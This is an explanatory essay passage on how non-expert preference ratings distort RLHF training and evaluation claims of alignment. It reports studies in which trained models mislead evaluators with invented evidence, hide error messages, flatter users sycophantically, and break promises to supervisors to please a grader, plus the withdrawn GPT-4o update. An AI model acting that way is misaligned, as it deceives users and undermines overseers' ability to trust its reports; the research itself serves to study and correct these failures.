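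If the polished answer contains the error, it wins 60% of votes. If the plain answer contains the error, the polished answer wins every vote, because raters choose it whether or not they notice. A unanimous vote would imply an infinite reward gap, so suppose also that 5% of votes are flipped at random. The polished answer then wins 59% and 95% of votes in the two cases. A reward model that can recognise both polish and errors has to satisfy

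reward for polish − penalty for error = ln(0.59 / 0.41) = 0.36

reward for polish + penalty for error = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

The solution is a reward of 1.65 for polish and a penalty of 1.29 for an error. The table compares these values with those for raters who notice every error.

| Raters | Reward for polish | Penalty for an error |
|---|---|---|
| Notice every error, 5% random flips | 0 | 2.94 |
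| Notice every error, 30% random flips | 0 | 0.85 |
| Miss 60% of errors, 5% random flips | 1.65 | 1.29 |

Random flips in preference labels weaken the penalty for errors without rewarding polish. Raters who miss errors create a reward for polish, even if they would all choose accuracy over polish whenever they saw the difference. When they miss 60% of errors, the reward model trained on their preferences scores the polished, faulty answer 0.36 higher than the plain, accurate one. If they missed 40%, the plain, accurate answer would score higher, but polish would still add 1.29 to an answer's score.

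These votes still have some value, since the highest-scoring answer is both polished and accurate. They do harm when the assistant has to choose between polish and accuracy. For example, an assistant that doesn't know the answer can admit it or bluff, and the bluff will usually read better. Crowd workers overlook more errors in assertive answers, so a reward model could also learn to favour an assertive tone.

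### What training does with the gap

When developers train an assistant to earn higher rewards, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. The penalty, called the KL divergence, measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. For any two answers, the best compromise between reward and penalty is

new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap / β)

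where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to give a strong or a weak answer and β is 0.5. With a reward gap of 1.5, training raises the chance of the strong answer from 50% to 95%. With a gap of 0.75, it rises only to 82%.

Halving β would fully make up for the smaller gap. Compression that shrinks every gap by the same factor therefore has the same effect as a stronger penalty, and developers may correct it unknowingly when they tune β until the assistant performs well. Random flips shrink large gaps more than small ones, so no single value of β can undo them.

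Small gaps can also slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers an assistant is likely to produce, both the reward and the true quality of the answers rise slowly. Halving every gap cuts the variance of the scores to a quarter. A reward model can put every pair in the right order and still score the answers too close together, so training with the more accurate of two reward models doesn't always improve the assistant faster.

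Weakening the penalty also amplifies the reward model's mistakes. Among the raters who miss 60% of errors, only 59% of votes favoured the polished, faulty answer over the plain, accurate one. If an assistant can give only these two answers and starts out equally likely to give either, it chooses the faulty one 67% of the time after training with a β of 0.5, and 97% of the time with a β of 0.1.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that light training makes an assistant agree with a user's false belief more often if the reward model, on average, scores agreeing answers above corrections. If the starting model almost always corrects the user, there is little agreement to amplify.

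To see how common such a bias is, the researchers took factual questions where a user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers freely and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers led to more agreement on the questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and to less agreement on the rest.

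Randomly flipping some votes can change the sign of such averages. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction in 60% of votes, while the tenth contains an absurd mistake and wins only 2%. Their reward gaps over the correction are 0.41 and −3.89, which average −0.02, so light training makes agreement slightly rarer. If a fifth of votes are flipped, the gaps become 0.24 and −1.31. The average rises to 0.09, and training makes agreement more common. Neither gap changes sign, but the average does because the flipped votes make the worst answer seem less bad than it was.

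Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but have not tested, that votes are more biased when people judge answers to their own questions, as on Arena, because they may share the misconception.

### Ties, margins and discarded votes

Developers also change the reward gap when they decide which votes to store. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset from Nvidia for which three to five people usually compared each pair of answers. Raters had to choose the better answer and rate it as slightly better, better or much better, for 1, 2 or 3 points. They could reject both answers but not declare a tie.

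For each pair, the team averaged the three most similar scores and rounded the result. It discarded 10% of pairs because even those three scores were more than two points apart, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs.

If three raters each see only a slight difference, this rule keeps the pair only when all three name the same winner. Suppose each rater independently chooses the strong assistant 68% of the time. All three choose it on 31% of pairs and all three choose the weak one on 3%, so the strong assistant wins 91% of the pairs kept. The reward gap is then 2.26, larger than the experts' 1.5. The rule also amplifies any bias the raters share. If each rater has a 60% chance of choosing a polished but faulty answer, that answer wins 77% of the pairs kept.

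Filtering raised agreement between raters from a kappa of 0.489 to 0.878. Agreement was bound to rise because the team removed the pairs and scores that disagreed, so the increase doesn't show that the remaining verdicts are right. An error that every rater missed would still pass the filter.

The stored margins contain useful information. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores on the five-point scale, 45.5% still had a consistent winner when raters compared the answers directly. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of using the margin, m. One requires the chosen answer to lead by about m before the loss becomes small:

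margin loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m))))

The other loss multiplies the ordinary loss by m, which is like including a "much better" vote three times in the training data. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better of two answers higher, the ordinary loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5, and the multiplied loss scored 92.7. A model trained to predict helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and the best combination of ratings and votes scored 94.1.

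Weighting each comparison by its margin gives compression another way to affect training. If a pharmacist marks the answer with an ibuprofen warning as much better and a lay person marks it as slightly better, they choose the same winner, but the lay person's comparison gets a third of the weight. If the lay person then marks a friendlier answer as much better on another pair, that comparison gets three times the weight of their comparison on the warning.

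Discarding ties can exaggerate a gap. Suppose raters choose the strong assistant on 30 of 100 pairs, the weak one on 10, and neither on 60. Without the ties, the strong assistant wins 75% of votes and the reward gap is 1.10. Counting each tie as half a win gives 60% and a gap of 0.41. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) recommends including ties in the formula. In a standard version,

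P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(gap − t)))

where t is the lead that raters need to see before they name a winner. Together with the matching formula for B, this gives a gap of 0.68 in the example. The researchers had no real human votes with ties to test their approach on, because these are expensive to collect.

### Training on judgements that nobody could check

In the best-known study of these dangers, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. The models they used are now obsolete. For the stories, they used a reward model based on Arena votes in one experiment and a reward model based on human judgements of similar answers in another. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few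 simple tests.

People then judged whether answers from before and after training were correct. They had three minutes for a question about a story and ten for a program. These limits did not apply to the people whose judgements had trained the reward models.

| Training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
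| Stories, task judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After training, the models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

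Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs may explain much of this. The training code cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length, so the model often couldn't have known the answer, and the reward models did not see the stories at all. When they repeated the experiment with Arena votes, using the full stories and a newer model, correctness rose along with the reward. They did not repeat the other two experiments or the human evaluations. The original team replied that shortened texts are common in training, and that real raters don't have time to check long articles either.

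A reward model without access to the story can only reward an argument for sounding right. The story experiments are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but they illustrate what could happen if raters were unable to check the facts. They also provide little evidence about expertise, because Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators with different skill levels.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this situation mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, raters see only part of what an assistant did, guess the rest, and choose whichever result has the higher expected value. In a simplified version of one of their examples, an assistant tries to install some software and fails. The failure is worth −5 to the user, and doing nothing would be worth 0. A rater who sees the error message gives the assistant −5. If the assistant hides the message, the rater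 sees an empty log and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing. The rater therefore gives it an expected value of −0.5, so training favours hiding the message.

Raters who are too suspicious may lead the assistant to produce long logs that nobody wants, to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues prove that if the behaviour that looks best to raters isn't really the best, it must involve misleading raters into overrating it, sacrificing real quality to avoid being underrated, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

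Knowing exactly what raters believe does not always solve this problem. If two outcomes look identical to raters, no number of comparisons can show how much better one of them is. In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best behaviour. A method that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck.

A lay person is in a similar position when they can read an entire answer about ibuprofen but don't know about the kidney risk that makes the answer dangerous.

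### Learning what the grader rewards

So far, the assistant has only picked up features that happened to earn rewards. It might also learn to work out what the grader wants. When the grader and the users agree, such an assistant behaves just like one that aims to help users, so ordinary tests can't distinguish the two.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models follow the grader or users by changing what the models believed. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. For example, one copy might be trained on documents in which the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed. A model that follows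 users should change its style in line with their preference, and one that follows the grader should change it in the opposite direction.

On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The same happened when the documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on some tests but doubtful on others.

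In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time after reading documents saying that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. It broke its promise 9% of the time when the documents reversed those preferences. The early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

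The grader in these documents was a program that scored code, so the study doesn't show that models learn to exploit human raters. But if the same tendency develops in training on human preferences, a model might exploit any rater blind spot it knows about, even if no stored vote has yet rewarded doing so.

### What better labels can repair

The simplest remedy is to ask more people about each pair and take the majority choice. This reduces noise, but it also makes a mistake that most raters share look like a firm preference. If non-experts choose the better answer 68% of the time and their mistakes are only noise, the majority of five independent raters will choose it on 81% of pairs, about as often as a single expert who chooses it 82% of the time. But if each rater has a 60% chance of missing an error and choosing the polished but faulty answer, the majority of five will choose that answer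 68% of the time.

A second approach gives reliable raters more weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that does this without an answer key. It first treats the majority verdict on each item as correct and estimates how often each rater makes each kind of mistake. It then uses those estimates to work out new verdicts, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. If the first chooses A and the others choose B, the odds in favour of A are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, so the method overrules the majority.

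Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, applies a similar idea to pairwise votes. It gives each rater k a reliability, ηk:

P(rater k prefers A) = ηk × P(A beats B) + (1 − ηk) × P(B beats A)

This is the formula for random flips, with a separate flip rate for each rater. It works well when some raters are careless and others are not, but it has no term for a preference for polished responses.

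Both methods share am-ELO's weakness of treating a specialist who notices errors that most raters miss as unreliable. A specialist who contradicts the consensus on 60% of pairs would seem to be right only 40% of the time, so Dawid and Skene's method would count that person's vote for answer A as evidence for answer B. Developers can prevent this by including some pairs for which they already know the better answer.

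Experts are too expensive to judge everything, so developers may prefer to send them only the hard pairs. In 2024, Lester James Miranda and colleagues, who created MultiPref, tested a related idea by training a program to decide which pairs should go to people and which to a language model. The same approach could divide pairs between experts and non-experts, but developers would need a way to tell which pairs are hard.

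Disagreement among non-experts is an obvious way to choose which pairs to send to an expert, but it works only if the raters' mistakes are independent. Suppose the polished answer in each pair contains an error, and each of three raters has a 60% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 72% of pairs, which go to an expert, and all miss the error on 22%, which no expert checks. If the same errors fool all three, they never disagree, so no pair goes to an expert and 60% of the verdicts are wrong.

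The gap in quality between the two models may not be a good guide to which comparisons need experts either. In MultiPref, Jha found that experts' and crowd workers' majority verdicts differed about as often when the models were closely matched (48%) as when they were far apart (51%), though both percentages depend on how one settles split votes. Jha expects such disagreements to affect reward models but did not train any to test this. Until someone does, it would be safer to assign experts by subject, for example by sending every question about medicines to a pharmacist, and to have experts check a random sample of the rest.

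Developers can also correct the reward directly if they know what the bias is. Shapira and colleagues calculate how small a penalty for agreeing with a false belief can be and still stop training from making such agreement more common. In the earlier example, subtracting 1.65 from the score of every polished answer would put the plain, accurate answer ahead. However, a program has to detect the unwanted feature, and the assistant may learn to exploit the program's mistakes.

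Expert-written rubrics deal with raters' missing knowledge more directly. Before anyone judges the answers, a specialist lists what a good one should contain and how many points each item is worth. For the question about ibuprofen, a pharmacist might give 5 points for warning about the kidneys, 2 for suggesting paracetamol and 1 for clear wording. A lay person or a language model can check an answer for these items without knowing any pharmacology. The terse, accurate answer would get 8 points and the friendly one 1, and a developer can use those totals as rewards.

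A specialist who spends an hour writing a rubric can improve thousands of judgements, but only on the points the specialist thought to include. If a pharmacist's rubric doesn't cover dosing, an answer could warn about the kidneys, suggest paracetamol, recommend a dangerous dose and still get full marks. Training rewards the assistant for exploiting any such gap it finds, so the pharmacist needs to read some of the highest-scoring answers during training and add whatever the rubric missed.

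## Claims that an assistant is aligned with its users

People who call an AI assistant aligned with its users usually mean that it does what users want or what is good for them. Developers often offer ratings as evidence. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, wrote that earlier language models were "not aligned with their users" because their answers could be untruthful, toxic or unhelpful, and they trained InstructGPT on human rankings to correct this. The argument from ratings to alignment has three premises:

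1. The raters are the assistant's users, or judge as its users would.
2. They rate the assistant highly, or no lower than a rival.
3. Their ratings reflect what users want, or what serves them.

If all three are true, the assistant is aligned with its users, or at least no worse aligned than the rival. A high score alone is weak evidence, because lenient raters give high scores to almost everything. Comparisons between assistants are more informative, but compression distorts them by narrowing the gap in ratings between strong and weak assistants.

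### What users want and what serves them

The third premise can mean at least three things. A person's expressed preference is what they choose given what they know now. Their informed preference is what they would choose if they understood the relevant facts. Their interests are whatever makes their life go better, whether or not they would choose it.

The man with the sore back may express a preference for the friendly answer that recommends ibuprofen. If he knew about the danger to his kidneys, he would presumably prefer the terse warning, which also serves his interest in staying healthy. But informed preferences and interests can differ too. He might understand the risk and take the ibuprofen anyway to get through a football match. Some philosophers define a person's interests as whatever that person would want if fully informed, in which case the two could not differ. Others think people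 can knowingly choose what is bad for them.

A novice's rating is direct evidence only of an expressed preference. Using it to support a claim about informed preference requires assuming that the facts the novice lacks would not have changed the rating. A claim about the novice's interests requires the further assumption that people choose what is good for them once they know the facts. Both assumptions are reasonable for a request to shorten an email, but the first is often false for a question about medicines.

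### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

The people who rate an assistant's answers often aren't its users. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues were unusually open about this in a section headed "Who are we aligning to?". Paid contractors ranked the answers, and most of them were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They followed the researchers' written instructions, and the researchers settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. The prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers, most of whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

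Many of the people who would eventually read the model's answers were the customers' customers. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that the two groups can want different things. For example, a business might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. The contractors couldn't take this into account because they couldn't see how a customer would use an answer.

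The contractors also agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so a model that always gave the answer one contractor preferred would have given another contractor the less preferred answer about a quarter of the time. The researchers concluded that no system can be aligned with everyone's preferences at once. They claimed only that their method could align a model with a particular group for a particular application, not that this was the right group.

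The researchers generally told contractors to skip tasks they lacked the knowledge for. This should remove questions that contractors know they can't judge, but not an answer like the friendly one about ibuprofen, which gives no hint that anything is missing. The researchers also told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions. If so, the model had learned the researchers' preference through the contractors.

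### Why similar ratings don't show that assistants are equal

Finding no significant difference between two assistants' ratings doesn't show that they are equally well aligned, because a small study can easily miss a large difference. A developer who wants to claim equal alignment needs an equivalence test. Before collecting any ratings, researchers choose a margin, the smallest gap that would matter. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap and call the assistants equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a gap above the margin and one to rule out an equally large gap in the other direction.

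For example, suppose each person rates both assistants on a five-point scale, and the margin is half a point. The gap between a person's two ratings varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.2. With n people, the interval is

mean gap ± t × 1.2 / √n

where t is about 1.8 for ten people and 1.7 for larger groups. The table shows three possible results.

| Raters | Mean gap | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
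|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 non-experts | 0.60 | −0.10 to 1.30 | No | Not shown |
| 100 non-experts | 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.35 | No | Yes |
| 36 experts | 0.90 | 0.56 to 1.24 | Yes | No |

The ten non-experts' ratings are compatible with both no gap and a gap of more than a point. The hundred non-experts' ratings show that people like them find the two assistants about equally helpful, but the experts' whole interval lies outside the equivalence margin. Both results can be correct, because each describes how one group rates the assistants. An equivalence test on non-experts' ratings can't show that the assistants are equally accurate, however many non-experts take part.

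The result also depends on the equivalence margin. Chi and colleagues' lay readers rated how desirable the friend's and the therapist's replies were, and the ratings were equivalent within 0.5 points but not within 0.4.

A sensible margin has to allow for compression. In the table, the non-experts' gap is a sixth of the experts', about the same proportion as Freitag and colleagues found in translation. At that rate, an expert gap of 0.5 would appear as a non-expert gap of 0.08, so non-expert ratings would have to meet a margin of 0.08. If non-experts truly saw no gap, a study would need about 50 of them to have an 80% chance of passing a test with a margin of 0.5, and about 1,800 with a margin of 0.08. The researchers would also need some expert ratings to measure the compression, and they could then report the experts' gap instead.

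### Users as the authority on their own aims

Defenders of user ratings can reply that ratings, though flawed, give users a say, and that nobody else is entitled to decide what users want. The man with the sore back must decide for himself how much risk to his kidneys he will accept for relief tonight. A pharmacist knows more about the risk but not about his priorities, and experts often misjudge what beginners need. Anyone who overrules users for their own good also needs a theory of what is good for them, and the people applying that theory would often work for a company that profits more from some answers than from others.

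This is a strong argument about aims, but a rating also depends on whether the user believes the answer achieves the aim, and users have no special authority over whether it does. If the man rates the friendly answer highly because he thinks it will safely relieve his pain, he is wrong by his own standard. A pharmacist who corrects him helps him get what he already wants.

Users are most reliable when judging tone, format and relevance, because they can see everything that matters in the answer. If someone says that a reply was too long or missed the point of their question, an expert who disagrees is probably mistaken about what that person wanted. This applies only to people who rate answers to their own questions, since a paid rater, like an expert, has to guess what the questioner wanted.

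The argument fails for errors that users don't notice, because they can't object to them. It also fails for long-term effects. A student might honestly give top marks to an assistant that writes every essay, because it seems helpful at the time, and find out in an exam months later that they have learned very little.

Emotional support is a harder case. Chi and colleagues worry about replies that endorse the writer's side of a conflict, but they accept that this can be appropriate, such as when the writer really was treated unfairly. If a person learns that a reply simply took their side and still prefers it, their expressed and informed preferences agree. A critic can then no longer object that the person overlooked something, and needs evidence of what happened afterwards to show that the reply was bad for them.

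### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please people by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. The ratings in this case came from real users, so the first premise was much better supported than it had been for InstructGPT.

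The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the company gave the new model to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the model. The company's automatic tests also looked good, but none of the ones it required before a release measured sycophancy.

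Some expert testers, however, had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable data and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call" and said that the testers had noticed something its other measures missed.

This episode supports only limited conclusions. The testers had not identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Their expertise was in how assistants behave, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a doctor or a lawyer would have noticed more than an ordinary user. OpenAI gave no figures for how much users liked the update. User feedback was also among the signals the company monitored over the following two days, when it realised something was wrong. The clearest lesson is that users can initially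 approve of an assistant that behaves in ways its own developer considers harmful.

Averaging the ratings may be part of the reason. Suppose the update pleased most people but encouraged one user in 10,000 to do something rash each week. A trial with 10,000 users would include about one such person, whose thumbs-down, if they gave one, would hardly change the average. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The same rate would affect 50,000 of them.

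OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over problems such as sycophancy even when user trials look good. In its first account, the company also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Later ratings and measured outcomes

Asking people to rate an assistant again later helps only if they have learned something in the meantime. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback on which answers were right more than doubled the gap between a reliable and an unreliable assistant. A useful delayed rating would therefore come after something that tests the answer, such as a blood test, an exam result or an audit of the spreadsheet.

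Delayed ratings have their own bias. People who were unhappy with an assistant may have stopped using it, so a survey of current users would mostly reach the satisfied ones. Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing participants at the start and later surveying all of them, including those who stopped using the assistant.

Randomised trials can measure outcomes instead of relying on ratings, but someone still has to choose which outcome to measure. After a conversation about a family quarrel, it could be the user's mood the next morning or whether the family is still speaking a year later, and an assistant might improve one at the expense of the other. Users can reasonably claim the right to choose, even if they can't judge which assistant does better on the outcome they choose.

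### Helping non-experts to judge

Another approach is to give non-experts help and then check their judgements against those of experts. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model by any method that doesn't involve the experts, who assess the result at the end. If a method works, it might also work on tasks that no expert knows enough to check.

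In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version with answer keys in place of experts. People chatted with an unreliable assistant while answering difficult exam questions, or questions about a long story they had only five minutes to read. They did better with the assistant than they or the assistant did alone. However, they learned the right answer after each question, which real users seldom do. The researchers also excluded two of the ten participants because they did too well without help.

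Later studies had less success. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people discussed questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban with a model that they knew was usually right. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked factual claims by Google's Gemini, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. The table shows how often the answers were right. The figures for Shi and colleagues use the most common answer among three raters, and those for Jain and colleagues cover only the claims the AI was least sure about.

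| Study and type of help | People alone | AI alone | People with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, chat about exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Bowman and colleagues, chat about stories | 49% | 67% | 77% |
| Recchia and colleagues, chat | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Jain and colleagues, search results and quotations | 69% | 60% | 73% |
| Shi and colleagues, three suggested answers | 62% | 65% | 62% |
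| Shi and colleagues, task split into steps | 62% | 63% | 65% |

In the study by Recchia and colleagues, people would have done better to accept the model's first answer. The team also reanalysed the earlier exam data and found that people were less likely to be right after longer conversations. They suggest that Bowman and colleagues' participants may have succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

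More time and better tools did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to research 48 questions online, for about 20 minutes each, after reading GPT-4's answer. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. Accepting GPT-4's answers would have made them right 75% of the time. Both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Researching an answer may therefore make raters more confident in a bad one.

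Raters can also become less independent of the AI without their overall accuracy falling. On questions that the AI got wrong, Shi and colleagues' raters were right about 37% of the time without help, 21% with three suggested answers, and 22% with the task split into steps. The raters who had help made up for this by being right more often when the AI was right. The comparison is observational, so differences between the raters could explain part of the change.

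If every question had only two possible answers, and raters marked the AI wrong whenever they disagreed with it, the formula for lay raters who looked for endorsement in emotional support would apply here too. Raters without help caught 36.7% of Sonnet's errors and accepted about 76% of its correct answers, so a true difference of 20 points between assistants would look like 2.6 points. With three suggested answers, it would look like 0.8. Splitting the task into steps had a smaller effect, reducing the apparent difference from 2.8 points to 2.2. Real tasks often have more than two possible answers, but the example shows how help can further narrow the apparent difference between assistants while leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged.

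The most promising help leaves out the AI's reasoning and verdict. When Jain and colleagues showed people only search results and quotations from websites, their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% on claims the AI had judged correctly. On claims the AI had judged wrongly, accuracy was 64% with this evidence and 62% without help, so the evidence did no detectable harm. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did even better if the AI was right but significantly worse if it was wrong.

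The benefit did not last. After more practice, the same pool of raters had improved from 75% to 83% accuracy on the full set of claims without help, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hard claims. Showing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now made the raters less accurate. Any form of help therefore needs retesting as raters gain experience.

Critiques written by an AI can also help people notice real faults. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024), raters with a relevant education judged language models' answers to 300 questions about climate change. GPT-4 wrote a critique of each answer and, for matters such as accuracy and completeness, supported its objections with quotations from Wikipedia. The researchers tested whether the critiques helped by writing 30 examples, each with a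 known fault. A majority of three raters found 77% of the faults with the critiques and 60% without them.

With only 30 examples, the difference is about 23 faults against 18, which could be chance. But raters also reported more problems in GPT-4's ordinary answers when they saw the critiques. People who had worked with critiques before but no longer had them fell in between, which suggests they had learned what to look for. Bulian and colleagues warn that a critique may also persuade raters of a fault that isn't there, or distract them from one it doesn't mention.

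Their results also show why a single helpfulness rating is risky. Among the models they tested, all now outdated, ChatGPT came first for style, clarity and correct language but no higher than fourth for accuracy, completeness and other measures of content. GPT-4 beat it on every measure of content but lost to it on most measures of presentation. A person who could judge only the writing would probably have preferred ChatGPT.

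To test claims about alignment with users, experts should judge whether an answer achieves what the user wanted. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) adapts sandwiching in this way for people who want software but can't fully describe it or check the result. The user guides the model, and an expert who took no part in the work then scores how closely the result matches the user's intention. This lets the user decide the aim without relying on them to find the bugs.

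A developer could use a similar method to estimate informed preferences. Users would rate two answers to their own question, read relevant evidence that doesn't say which answer is better, and then rate the answers again. If the man with the sore back switches to the terse warning after reading the leaflet that came with his blood pressure tablets, his first rating was a poor guide to what he wanted. If he doesn't switch, he may have understood the leaflet and accepted the risk, or he may have misunderstood it. To find out which, a pharmacist should ask a sample of people who didn't switch what they think the leaflet means.
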